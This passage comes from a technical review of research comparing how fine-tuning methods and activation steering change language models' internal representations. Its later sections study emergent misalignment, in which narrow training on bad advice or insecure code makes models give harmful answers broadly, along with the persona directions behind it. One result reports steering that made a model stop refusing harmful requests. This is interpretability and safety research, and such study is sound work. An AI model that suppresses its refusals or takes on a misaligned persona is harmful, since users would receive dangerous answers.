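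A more direct experiment compared LoRA with training the same matrices without the limit on rank. The two methods taught four traits, such as a persona or an answer format, about equally well. The unrestricted updates had a median stable rank of 47, whereas a rank-8 LoRA update cannot exceed 8. Keeping only the constant part preserved 87% of LoRA's gain and 69% of the unrestricted update's. In SmolLM2-1.7B, it preserved 93% of LoRA's gain but only 2% of the unrestricted update's, so the two edits worked differently in that model despite performing equally well.

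Gröger and colleagues also compared LoRA with in-context learning, where examples in the prompt show the model what to do and no weights change. The constant part of the change produced by these examples was nearly orthogonal to the constant part of LoRA's change, and it accounted for less of the gain. Yet the two methods' overall changes in hidden states became more aligned in later layers, whereas similarity fell with depth in Nikolich and colleagues' experiment.

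### Directions that steer a model but detect little

The contrast between effect and direction is even clearer for activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compares steering to LoRA and ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which trains a low-rank change to the activations. It limits every method to one direction per layer.

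For steering, they first trained a probe to detect a concept, such as a request for C++ code, and took its direction $d$. They then trained a second vector $c$ on ten example answers to set how strongly to push:

$$\tilde h = h + (c \cdot [h, 1])\, d$$

On ten tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged 86.3% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for LoRA and 76.8% for ReFT. The ranking varied between models, and ReFT was best on the smallest one. On a further task, only steering succeeded in making the model stop refusing harmful requests.

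Hsu and colleagues then tested how well each method's directions detected the concepts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe directions had an average accuracy of 96.1% across layers, compared with 70.6% for LoRA's directions, 68.9% for ReFT's and 66.4% for random ones. If LoRA's and ReFT's directions had been close to the probe's, they would probably have detected the concepts about as well. But the test favours the probe directions, because Hsu and colleagues chose them to separate prompts of the same kind, while LoRA and ReFT were not trained on those labels.

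The direction $d$ did not have to come from a probe. When Hsu and colleagues used a random direction instead and trained only $c$, average accuracy across all 11 tasks was 72.4%, compared with 86.5% for probe directions, though random directions were competitive on six tasks. Random directions reached only 32.0% when the strength was held constant instead of trained.

The formula explains part of this. Apart from the constant term, it is a rank-one update that reads along $c$ and writes along $d$. Here the write direction is random and training adapts the read direction. In Nikolich and colleagues' LoRA runs, the read directions depended heavily on the random starting matrix, and training found consistent write directions. So either direction can be largely arbitrary if training can adapt the other. However, Hsu and colleagues' random write directions failed on several tasks, including summarisation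 and an ornate writing style.

### When the edits converged

| Comparison | Held fixed | Varied | Did the edits converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, rejection sampling, RIFT | Stored answers, learning rate, initial LoRA matrices | Weights on right and wrong answers | Yes, cosine about 0.97 |
| SFT, offline GRPO | Same | Same, with negative weights for wrong answers | Partly, 0.74 |
| SFT, DFT | Same | Weight on each token | Partly, 0.57 |
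| Two SFT seeds | Everything except the seed | Initial LoRA matrices | Write side 0.99, read side 0.07 |
| SFT, DPO | Pool of answers, initial LoRA matrices | Loss, number of examples, learning rate | Barely, 0.06 |
| SFT, online GRPO | Untuned model, LoRA setup | Loss, source of answers, learning rate, steps | Barely, 0.025 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Series of models | Starting point, loss, data | No, near 0 and often slightly negative |
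| SFT and reinforcement learning from one base, controlled pair | Data and compute | Training method | Yes, nearly identical |
| ES, GRPO | Untuned model, training examples | Use of gradients | No, but ES is mostly noise |
| LoRA, shift adapter | Base model, tasks | Trainable parameters | Partly, 0.64 for the mean shift |
| LoRA, in-context examples | Base model, tasks | Weights or prompt | No for the mean shift, more in late layers |
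| LoRA, ReFT, probe directions | Base model, one direction per layer | How the direction is found | Probably not |

Edits were most alike when training routes used the same stored answers, started from the same LoRA matrices and weighted the answers in similar ways. Switching between losses such as SFT, rejection sampling and RIFT mattered less than their different names suggest. DFT was an exception, because reweighting individual tokens changed the update considerably even with everything else fixed. By contrast, the controlled pair of SFT and reinforcement-learning runs made nearly the same edit.

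But update size could explain much of the same pattern. Every near-zero cosine between whole weight updates from different methods involves an update that is small or mostly random. DPO's update was 13 times smaller than SFT's, and online GRPO's was about ten times smaller. In the sequential runs, the update from the reinforcement-learning stage was 6 to 250 times smaller than the combined update, and the ES update was almost all noise. Small or noisy updates may not match well even between two runs of the same method. Until repeat runs show how closely each method's updates match from run to run, a near-zero cosine is not good evidence that two methods have found different solutions.

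## Why late layers differ most

In Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, DPO and offline GRPO differed more from the other methods in the late layers than in the early ones. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's activations most near the output. Two models that both change mostly in their late layers have more room to differ there, so late divergence may not reflect anything specific to the two training methods.

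### How the change grows with depth

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the released base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four models from the open OLMo 2 family, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32B model, which has 64 layers, CKA between the base and SFT activations stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift rose more abruptly, from below 1 through most of the network to more than 12 in the last five layers. Activations also get larger towards the output, which inflates the mean shift, but overall scale doesn't affect CKA.

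Late edits also use more directions. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, on four separate tasks and decomposed the centred activation differences. The table shows how much of their squared size lies along the strongest direction:

| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 89.3% | 20.3% |
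| Logical inference | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| Tool calling | 74.8% | 17.7% |
| School mathematics | 68.0% | 17.2% |

One direction accounts for most of the edit at layer 7, but a third or less at layer 22. These results come from one small model, and the tool-calling run had only 50 training examples. Chopra's decomposition also used one row per token, so a few tokens with very large changes could have produced the dominant direction at layer 7. Repeating the decomposition without those tokens would test this.

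### 240 runs, with and without equal steps

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) reports 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including transformers, a state-space model and a recurrent network. The training objectives were forms of language modelling and sentence-representation learning. None of the runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

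Billa compared activations before and after training at seven depths, using Procrustes distance. This distance ranges from 0, when a rotation makes the activations match, to at most 1.41. Billa fitted a straight line to the seven distances. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training, meaning that the change tended to grow towards the output.

However, the slope can be positive even when the last layers didn't change most. The SimCSE objective trains a model to give similar vectors to two slightly perturbed passes of the same sentence. When Billa applied it to Pythia-160m, the distance was 0.13 at 10% depth, 1.18 at 40%, 1.14 at 90% and 0.57 at the last layer. The slope was still 0.42 because the first value was so low. The 189 positive slopes are therefore better evidence that early layers change little than that the last layers change most.

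The profiles also vary between models. In BERT-base, the last layer accounted for 41% of the CKA change summed over the seven depths, while in GPT-2 medium it accounted for 98%. In one GPT-2 run, the Procrustes distance jumped from 0.15 at 90% depth to 0.80 at the end. Common software returns GPT-2's last activations after a final normalisation step that isn't applied to earlier ones. If Billa's measurements include that step, it may have caused part of the jump.

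Billa then used an equal-step control to test whether the slopes arise because late layers receive larger updates. After each optimiser step, the control rescales every layer's update to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights, without changing its direction. The table shows the results for runs that continued each model's original training objective. The last two columns, calculated from Billa's figures, give the change at the last layer divided by the change at 10% depth.

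| Model | Slope, ordinary | Slope, equal steps | Last/early, ordinary | Last/early, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.27 | 0.24 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| OPT-125m | 0.21 | 0.30 | about 40 | 4.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.51 | 0.61 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.13 | 0.00 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, each layer's MLP reads the output of its attention part, and the slope survived in 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective. Pythia and CodeGen run the two parts in parallel on the same input, and the slope stayed clearly positive only for CodeGen's two language-modelling objectives. But among larger models trained to predict the next token, Pythia-1.4B had a larger equal-step slope (0.27) than OPT-1.3B (0.10), so block design alone doesn't determine whether the slope survives.

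The ratios fell in all four models, even where the slope rose. Equal-step training changed the activations more at every depth. Because a slope measures an absolute difference, it can persist even when the change becomes much less concentrated in late layers. The Procrustes distance has an upper limit, which compresses large ratios somewhat, but the distances for BERT and OPT were far below that limit.

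The control can also create change in early layers. With SimCSE, the equal-step slope was negative or about zero in all four next-token models tested. Billa attributes this to near-zero gradients in early layers, where rescaling mostly amplifies noise. Over 15,625 steps of 0.1%, the number used for the larger models, steps in independent random directions would move a layer by about 12.5% of the size of its weights. So if the slope disappears under equal steps, that doesn't prove that unequal steps caused the original slope.

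### Five explanations and their predictions

Several causes could produce late divergence between models A and B, and more than one may operate at once.

| Possible cause | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers receive larger or more consistent gradients | The profile flattens when all layers move equally far | Rerun with equal steps |
| Early differences accumulate in the residual stream | Late layers' own changes are no larger than early ones | Measure each layer's own contribution |
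| Late layers serve the loss and output format | Divergence shrinks when both routes teach the same format | Vary the format and the method separately |
| Late edits spread over more directions | Subspace overlap recovers when $k$ grows with depth | Choose $k$ separately for each layer |
| Late differences include components with no effect on the output | Exchanging late layers hardly changes behaviour | Swap single layers between A and B |

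### Gradient size and consistency

Zhao and colleagues suggest that late layers change most because the training signal weakens as it travels back from the loss. When they fine-tuned OLMo2-13B, the update to the attention weights grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. Across layers, the size of the update correlated at −0.79 with the cosine similarity between base and SFT activations. But any two quantities that change steadily with depth will be correlated, so this is weak evidence that one causes the other.

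Larger gradients also don't automatically produce larger steps, because Adam rescales them. The consistency of a layer's gradients matters more, because steps in the same direction add up while noisy steps partly cancel.

Making every step the same length does not remove this effect, because the total distance each layer travels can still differ. If late layers have more consistent gradients, they will still end up farther from where they started. Researchers could instead rescale each layer's total update after training, so that every layer has moved the same distance relative to the size of its weights, and then measure the profile again. Rescaling might damage the model, so they would also need to check its accuracy.

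### Differences that accumulate

The residual stream carries early differences forward, so they can add up with depth. Suppose fine-tuning changes each layer's contribution to the stream by the same amount. If these changes are perpendicular to one another, the total difference grows with the square root of the number of layers. If they all point the same way, it grows in proportion to the number of layers. From layer 35 to layer 40, the total would rise by 7% in the perpendicular case and 14% in the parallel case.

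Such accumulation could explain a gradual rise, but not the sudden jump in the mean shift that Zhao and colleagues found in the last five layers. Either the late layers' own contributions changed more, or those layers amplified the differences they received.

Billa also trained models with the bottom half of their layers frozen. In GPT-2 medium, this reduced the change at 40% depth by two thirds, from 0.049 to 0.016, but the change at the last layer fell only from 0.80 to 0.76. In OPT-125m, freezing reduced the change at 40% depth by about three quarters and the change at the last layer by 8%. The late change therefore hardly depended on updates to the early layers. The test is imperfect because the upper layers may have compensated by learning more, and because activations in the frozen layers still changed a little, presumably because the embeddings remained trainable.

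A more direct method separates what a layer's new weights do from what its altered input does. Let $f_\ell(h)$ be what layer $\ell$ adds to the stream when it receives $h$, with 0 marking the base and A the fine-tuned model. Then

$$f_\ell^A(h^A) - f_\ell^0(h^0) = \underbrace{f_\ell^A(h^0) - f_\ell^0(h^0)}_{\text{layer's own change}} + \underbrace{f_\ell^A(h^A) - f_\ell^A(h^0)}_{\text{effect of altered input}}$$

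To compare A with B, a researcher takes three steps at each layer:

1. Record the base model's activations entering the layer.
2. Feed those same activations to the corresponding layer of the base, A and B.
3. Subtract the base layer's output from the outputs of the other two, then compute CKA and subspace overlap on the differences.

Neither model's earlier edits can affect these scores. If A and B still diverge more in late layers, accumulation is not the reason.

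Weight updates provide another check, since the update to layer 36 does not include the updates to earlier layers. Offline GRPO's update became more perpendicular to SFT's in the last five layers. Accumulation in the residual stream cannot directly cause this, but it could contribute indirectly, because altered activations change the gradients that later layers receive.

### Late layers and the output format

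Late layers turn activations into a form that the output matrix can decode. Zhao and colleagues tested this by applying the output matrix to intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. In OLMo2-32B, next-token accuracy was below 5% for most of the first 50 layers and rose to more than 60% on MMLU within the last 14. A fine-tuning method that changes the wording, length or layout of answers will probably change these layers even if the underlying skill stays the same.

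Billa's experiments partly support this explanation. For each objective, Billa measured how differently it and the model's original training objective would push the last layer's activations. In eight of nine models, objectives that differed more tended to give steeper slopes ($p \approx 0.039$). Each model had only four or five objectives, so the correlation for each model is imprecise.

BERT-base had its steepest slope on the task of predicting whether one sentence follows another. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "yes" for 88% of the inputs, although "yes" was correct for only half. Fine-tuning had to correct this bias, and the resulting change was largest near the output. An error in how the model outputs its answers can therefore lead to a large change in the late layers.

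In Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, the SFT and RIFT models were similar at every layer, which also fits the format explanation because both learned from the same style of answer. The DPO model's answers were much longer, and its activations diverged in the late layers. To separate format from method, researchers could train models with SFT and DPO on the same problems in two formats, one ending with "42" and the other with "The answer is 42." If changing the format changes the late-layer activations as much as changing the method does, late-layer divergence is poor evidence that the two methods train the skill differently.

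### How spreading lowers the overlap

When an edit uses many directions of similar strength, the strongest few are partly arbitrary. Suppose A and B edit exactly the same $r$ directions with nearly equal strength, and small random differences decide which $k$ of them come out on top. The expected overlap is then

$$\text{overlap} \approx \frac{k}{r}$$

With $k = 5$, the score is 1 if the edit uses 5 directions and 0.25 if it uses 20, even though A and B share all their directions in both cases. Overlap at a fixed $k$ can therefore fall with depth only because the edits in later layers are spread over more directions.

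Chopra's figures suggest that the effect could be large, since $k = 1$ captures far less of the edit at layer 22 than at layer 7. A researcher could choose $k$ at each layer so that the subspace holds 80% of the edit's squared size, then rescale the overlap so that 0 is chance and 1 is the same-recipe overlap. Both baselines must be computed separately for each layer, partly because late directions may vary more between seeds.

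Spreading cannot lower CKA or the cosine between whole updates in this way, because neither measure discards directions beyond $k$. If these scores also fall with depth, the drop has another cause.

### Differences that hardly reach the output

Some differences between late activations may have almost no effect on what the model writes. Suppose A and B differ at the last layer by 3 units along direction $p$ and 0.3 units along direction $q$. If the output matrix changes a token's score by 0.01 per unit of $p$ and by 2 per unit of $q$, the difference along $p$ changes the score by 0.03 and the difference along $q$ changes it by 0.6. Direction $p$ accounts for 99% of the squared difference between the activations but only about 5% of the change in score.

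Such differences may build up more easily in late layers. A change at layer 5 passes through every later layer, and any of them might transform it in a way that raises the loss. A change at the last layer passes only through the final normalisation and the output matrix, so training may do less to remove useless changes there.

To test this, a researcher can replace the component of A's activations along $p$ with B's and measure how much A's next-token probabilities change. If they hardly change, the difference between the models along $p$ has little effect on the output for those prompts. The same test is useful at earlier layers, where a small difference can have a large effect because later layers amplify it.

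### What happens when layers change places

Swapping layers between models can test whether the edits matter for behaviour. Zhao and colleagues did this with blocks of layers from base and SFT models. When they put the first fifth of the SFT layers into the base version of OLMo2-13B, MMLU accuracy fell by 0.001. The last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and a middle block raised it by 0.003. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a single accuracy score has a standard error of about 0.004. Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison less noisy, but these differences are still too small to show which layers matter.

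In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) found larger differences between layers. They fine-tuned five models on five datasets, put small groups of the original layers back into each fine-tuned model, and measured how much the test loss rose. Each model's layers ranked similarly across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87.

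The loss tended to rise most at layers whose activations differed most from their neighbours' before fine-tuning. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, these were layers 8 to 14 of 32, and the rank correlation between this difference and the loss was at least 0.83 on every dataset. Undoing the edits in the middle of this model therefore seems to have harmed performance more than undoing those near the end. The relation was weak or absent in the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, so it may not hold for models without earlier instruction tuning.

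The rise in loss measures how much the model depends on an edit, not how large the edit is. A small change at layer 10 could matter more than a large one at layer 31. The layers with the largest rise in loss therefore aren't necessarily those that fine-tuning modifies most, although Liu and colleagues describe them that way.

These experiments exchange layers with the model from before fine-tuning. To compare two training routes, a researcher can instead replace A's layer $\ell$ with B's and test the behaviour that both routes taught. Repeating this for every layer shows how interchangeable the two models are at each depth. The comparison also needs swaps between two runs of A's route as a baseline, since even those may lose some accuracy. If B's late layers work in A as well as those from A's repeat run, the difference between A's and B's late layers matters little for that behaviour. If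 single swaps work but exchanging several late layers together does not, the edits in those layers may depend on one another.

### When the largest changes are not the most important

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) directly compared the size of internal changes with their causal importance. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured changes in attention patterns, in CKA and in how well the logit lens recovered the answer from each layer. In all four models, the largest CKA changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

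To estimate importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores connections between components such as attention heads and MLPs:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks key information, such as the words that reveal a review's sentiment.
2. For each connection, record how the corruption changes the signal it carries.
3. Multiply that change by the gradient of the task score with respect to the receiving component's input. The task score is how far the correct answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong answer.
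4. Keep the 400 connections with the largest results and add up their scores by layer.

The product in step 3 estimates how much the task score would change if only that connection carried the corrupted signal. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the layers whose attention patterns or activations had changed most. Li and colleagues call the relation between change and importance weak, but they report no layer-by-layer correlation.

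They checked the estimates by replacing the signals on the top 400 connections with corrupted ones. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections, so the estimates do identify connections that matter more than average. But the large drop from random replacements is hard to reconcile with their finding that the top 400 connections alone preserve at least 90% of performance, because a random 400 out of tens of thousands would include few of the top 400.

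A component can also be important even when its edit is not. An attention head might be essential to translation before and after fine-tuning without changing at all. It would score high on importance and low on change, even if every edit elsewhere in the model was useful. The two measures should therefore differ somewhat whenever fine-tuning relies on abilities the base model already has.

To study interference between tasks, Li and colleagues also froze the components important for both of two tasks and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of them. Performance on the other task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine comparisons, by 2% to 84%. This suggests that changes to shared components cause some of the forgetting. However, they report no control that froze the same number of random components, and freezing almost any part of a model may reduce forgetting. The test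 also doesn't compare the components that changed a lot with those that mattered a lot.

Zhao and colleagues trained LoRA on separate segments of OLMo 2 models while keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. On GSM8K, training only the last fifth of the 1B model gave 13.5% accuracy, compared with 19% for LoRA in all layers. In the 7B model, training only the second fifth from the input gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for all layers. They also split the 13B model into ten segments and tested it on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. Accuracy was highest, at 47.7%, when they trained only the fifth segment, and lowest, at 38.2%, when they trained only the last, where layers usually change most.

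## Whether a task has a canonical direction

A canonical direction for a task is a single direction in activation space that every successful fine-tuning method would have to change. If such a direction exists, developers could monitor or remove it in any model fine-tuned from the same base, whatever the method. Divergence between two methods seems to be evidence against a canonical direction and convergence evidence for one, but neither is conclusive.

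### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Suppose several training routes all teach a base model to decline questions about drug doses. There may be one direction that none of them can do without. Or the edits may share a leading component, to which each route adds something of its own. Or the routes may have found separate solutions that work equally well. For two routes A and B, these hypotheses predict:

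| Measurement | One required direction | Shared component, different remainders | Separate solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap at $k=1$ | High if the required direction is also the strongest | High | Near chance |
| Overlap at larger $k$ | Above chance once $k$ is large enough to include the direction | Falls towards chance | Near chance |
| Removing A's direction from B | B loses the behaviour | B loses part of the behaviour | B hardly changes |
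| Adding A's direction to the base | Can produce the behaviour | Can produce the behaviour | Can produce the behaviour |

The last row is the same for all three hypotheses because a direction can be enough to produce a behaviour without being the only way to produce it.

The cosine between whole edits doesn't distinguish the hypotheses well either. If a fraction $f$ of the squared size of each edit lies along a common direction, and the remainders are unrelated, the cosine is $f$. Under these assumptions, the cosine of 0.06 between the SFT and DPO weight updates would mean that the two methods share 6% of the squared size of their edits. That 6% could be everything that matters for the task or have nothing to do with it.

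### The argument from divergence

The argument against a canonical direction has three premises:

1. If a task has a canonical direction, every successful route edits it.
2. Routes A and B both succeed at the task.
3. The edits that A and B make in the late layers diverge.

Edits that diverge overall don't show that the task has no canonical direction. They can still have one direction in common, and they can share a direction in the middle layers but not in the late ones. For the conclusion to follow, the third premise would have to be that the edits share no direction at any layer.

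The first premise is true by definition, but a model can depend on a direction that training never edited. Suppose a later layer multiplies the activation along $p$ by a weight, and the model declines to answer if the result is at least 4. In the base model, a dosage question has an activation of 2 along $p$ and the weight is 1, so the result is 2 and the model answers. Route A raises the activation to 4, while route B raises the weight to 2. At the layer before this weight, A's $\Delta H$ lies along $p$ and B's is zero. Yet removing $p$ from the activations would make both models answer again, so both need $p$ even though training didn't edit a common direction.

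The second premise is often doubtful, because models with equal scores may behave differently. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models, each fine-tuned on up to 13 datasets. Some models with similar overall rates of misalignment had very different behavioural profiles. Two such models may have different edits because they learned different things.

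The same training data can also produce different behaviour depending on the fine-tuning method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 pieces of code with unmentioned security flaws, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. When asked questions unrelated to code, the LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully fine-tuned model 0.3%.

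Drake and Eberstadt also computed a "persona" direction, the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned ones. The cosine between this direction and the model's average change was +0.11 for LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. The two models also differ in the behaviour this direction is supposed to represent, so the opposite signs may reflect that difference rather than two successful solutions to the same task.

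The third premise has problems even when behaviour matches. Part of the difference may come from the method rather than the task. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model against the persona direction almost as far as fine-tuning on insecure code did. The average cosines over four runs were −0.065 for secure code and −0.073 for insecure code, so the negative sign has little to do with the flaws in the code. Late activations can also differ a great deal with hardly any effect on the output.

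The routes might also share an early direction but express it differently later. For example, A and B might both move dosage questions along $p$ at layer 15. A's later layers could then turn this into "I can't give doses" and B's into "Please ask your pharmacist", using perpendicular directions at layer 30. Removing $p$ at layer 15 would stop both models from declining, but comparing them only at layer 30 would not reveal this.

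Low overlap between routes may also be no lower than the overlap between repeat runs of one route. Averaging over seeds can help here. If only a fraction $f$ of each run's squared size is shared and the rest varies randomly from run to run, the cosine between the average of $n$ runs of A and the average of $n$ runs of B is

$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)/n}$$

With $f = 0.06$, the cosine is 0.06 for single runs and 0.56 for averages of 20 runs. If the remainder is specific to each method instead of random, averaging doesn't remove it and the cosine stays low. Twenty runs of each method take a lot of compute, but they are feasible for small models.

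### The argument from convergence

Conversely, even if many successful fine-tuning methods edit the same direction, the task may not require it. The methods might share the direction for some other reason, and an untried method might work without it.

Two models' directions can be similar because their training data are similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models and compared them across layers. The mean cosine was 0.77 between models trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, but −0.04 between models trained on bad medical advice and on insecure code. Both advice datasets consist of people asking for advice and receiving a harmful reply, whereas the insecure-code dataset consists of programming tasks.

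To test whether format matters, Li and colleagues rewrote the medical dataset as code, keeping the harmful content but putting it in fields such as the number of weeks since a patient started a new exercise routine. The directions from the two versions had a cosine of 0.46, compared with 0.80 between medical advice and a chat dataset about unpopular aesthetic tastes. Datasets with the same format therefore gave more similar directions than datasets with the same content. Changing the format also reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, so weaker misalignment may explain some of the lower cosine.

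The shared base model is another possible reason. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can raise the cosine between any two directions extracted from them. Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine of about 0.80 between the persona directions of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. After whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, the cosine was about 0.31, so a much smaller shared component remained. Shared directions can also be unrelated to what training taught, as in the DPO control with half of its labels swapped.

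The base model may have already learned a direction for careless or malicious speakers in pretraining, which many fine-tuning methods then use because it is the easiest way to reduce the loss. Such a direction would be very useful for monitoring, although the task wouldn't strictly require it. Researchers can test this explanation by blocking the direction during training and checking whether the model still learns the behaviour.

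Researchers can also search for other solutions without blocking anything. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raise the learning rate to push the model out of its current solution. They found no run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but gave clearly better-aligned answers on other topics, and the differences shrank as they evaluated more answers. This is weak evidence against separate solutions, because every run used LoRA and the same data. Drake and Eberstadt changed the method instead of the schedule and found a solution with little broad misalignment, but they trained on insecure code instead of financial advice.

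### Testing one model's direction in another

Interventions provide better evidence than similarity scores. To test whether models A and B depend on the same direction, a researcher can:

1. Collect answers that show the trained behaviour and answers that don't, and record A's activations on both.
2. Subtract the mean activation of the second group from that of the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives A's direction $d_A$. The same steps in B give $d_B$.
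3. Remove $d_A$ from B's activations while B generates answers, by replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (d_A \cdot h)\,d_A$.
4. Measure how much of the behaviour disappears, and compare this with the effect of removing $d_B$ from B.
5. Add $d_A$ to the activations of the base model and measure whether the behaviour appears.

The cosine between the two directions roughly predicts how much removing $d_A$ will affect B. Suppose B's behaviour depends on a component of strength $s$ along $d_B$, and the cosine between $d_A$ and $d_B$ is $c$. Removing $d_A$ from that component leaves $s(1-c^2)$ along $d_B$, which is 36% of the original strength when the cosine is 0.8 and about 10% when it is 0.95. If removing $d_A$ has a much larger effect on B than this predicts, the two models probably depend on something else that $d_A$ captures.

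Removing a direction that carries as much variance as $d_A$ but has no known link to the behaviour is a fairer control than the usual one, which is to remove a random direction. A random direction in 5,120 dimensions typically carries about 1/5,120 of the variance, while an extracted direction may carry several per cent. The researcher should also check that B's answers remain coherent and that B can still do other tasks, since a damaged model may stop showing the behaviour even if $d_A$ has no specific role in it.

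The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer and the timing. Later layers may rebuild a direction removed at only one layer. Removing a direction from a finished model is also a different test from blocking it throughout training, because the finished model may have learned several ways to express the behaviour, all of which depended on the direction at first.

### Emergent misalignment from different training data

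Soligo and colleagues (2025) applied this test to several LoRA models, all fine-tuned from one instruction-tuned model on different narrow datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives their main results. The cosines between the models' misalignment directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. In one model, removing the direction found at layer 24 had these effects:

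| Where the direction is removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 17% |
| From the activations at layer 24 | 4% |
| From the activations at every layer | 0.25% |
| From the LoRA update itself | 13% |

Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data with other LoRA settings reduced misalignment by 90% and 78%. These results suggest that misalignment requires a particular direction in models trained on similar data, or at least that these models share a very dominant component.

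The LoRA update in the last row of the table writes a single direction, whose cosine with the misalignment direction was only 0.04. Removing the misalignment direction from the update therefore took away just 0.16% of the squared size of its output, and most of the misalignment remained. But removing the same direction from the activations eliminated almost all of the misalignment. The natural explanation is that the update writes a different direction, which later layers convert into the misalignment direction. A comparison of weight updates could then find no overlap between two models that depend on the same direction in their activations.

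Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning on different tasks changes overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. This suggests that the changes share a component, but LoRA runs that start from the same random matrix can overlap for that reason alone.

Li and colleagues got a very different result with models whose training data were less similar. In a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction at one layer reduced this to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the original rate to 15.28%.

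The cosine between the medical and insecure-code directions was between −0.10 and 0.02 at every layer, so removing the insecure-code direction took away at most 1% of the medical one. The increase must therefore come from some other role the removed direction plays in the medical model. For example, models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, and the extracted direction might partly represent that tendency. Li and colleagues' comparison lacks a random-direction control, which would show whether removing other directions at this layer also increases misalignment.

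This result supports separate solutions for advice and code, but the two models may not have learned the same behaviour. Both get high scores from a judge that looks for harmful answers, a category broad enough to cover different behaviours.

Li and colleagues also found that a trained model was most misaligned on prompts that resembled its training data. They measured how far each test prompt's activation in the original model was from the average activation of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the trained model's answer averaged −0.73. When they instead instructed four original models to be evil, the models gave harmful answers, but harmfulness was almost unrelated to distance on average. These results show that training data influence which prompts are affected. They do not rule out a shared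 direction, because training could move prompts close to the training data farther along that direction than distant ones.

### Blocking the direction during training

The persona-subspace study examines whether emergent misalignment requires a direction that exists before fine-tuning. It extracted its subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misaligned training. The model processed each answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflects how the prompt described the speaker.

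The four strongest persona directions from each of four subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. This fits a component shared across subjects plus a remainder that differs for each. But the same procedure with contrasting writing styles gave a higher overlap, 0.80, so high overlap across subjects is not unique to persona. The shared persona subspace was mostly distinct from the style subspace, with an overlap of 0.18.

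The study then removed the persona subspace from the activations, or added it, at different times:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, at the highest dose with coherent answers | 45.4% |

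Removing the subspace only after training eliminated about 36% of the misalignment, with a confidence interval from 17% to 52%. This suggests that the misalignment needed the subspace to form, but that the finished model could still produce some of it without the subspace. If so, a model can have a required direction during training but only a shared component afterwards.

The experiment is hard to interpret because blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the narrow subject it was trained on. The share of answers with this narrow behaviour fell from 90% to zero. The intervention may therefore have stopped the model from taking on any bad character, or from learning most of what the training data taught. The narrow and broad measures are also not independent, because both come from the same judge's alignment scores.

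By contrast, blocking weight changes in the subspace barely affected misalignment. When the study removed the subspace from the gradients of the matrices that write to the residual stream, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Like the LoRA update in Soligo and colleagues' model, the restricted training could still produce misalignment without writing directly into the subspace.

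In other attempts to block a direction, the model learned an alternative. The study cites work by Chen and colleagues in which a penalty on a trait's direction failed because the model represented the trait along different directions. It also cites an experiment in which misalignment returned in a second round of training despite a penalty on the features associated with it. These cases suggest that training can reach separate solutions, at least when it discourages a direction without removing it completely.

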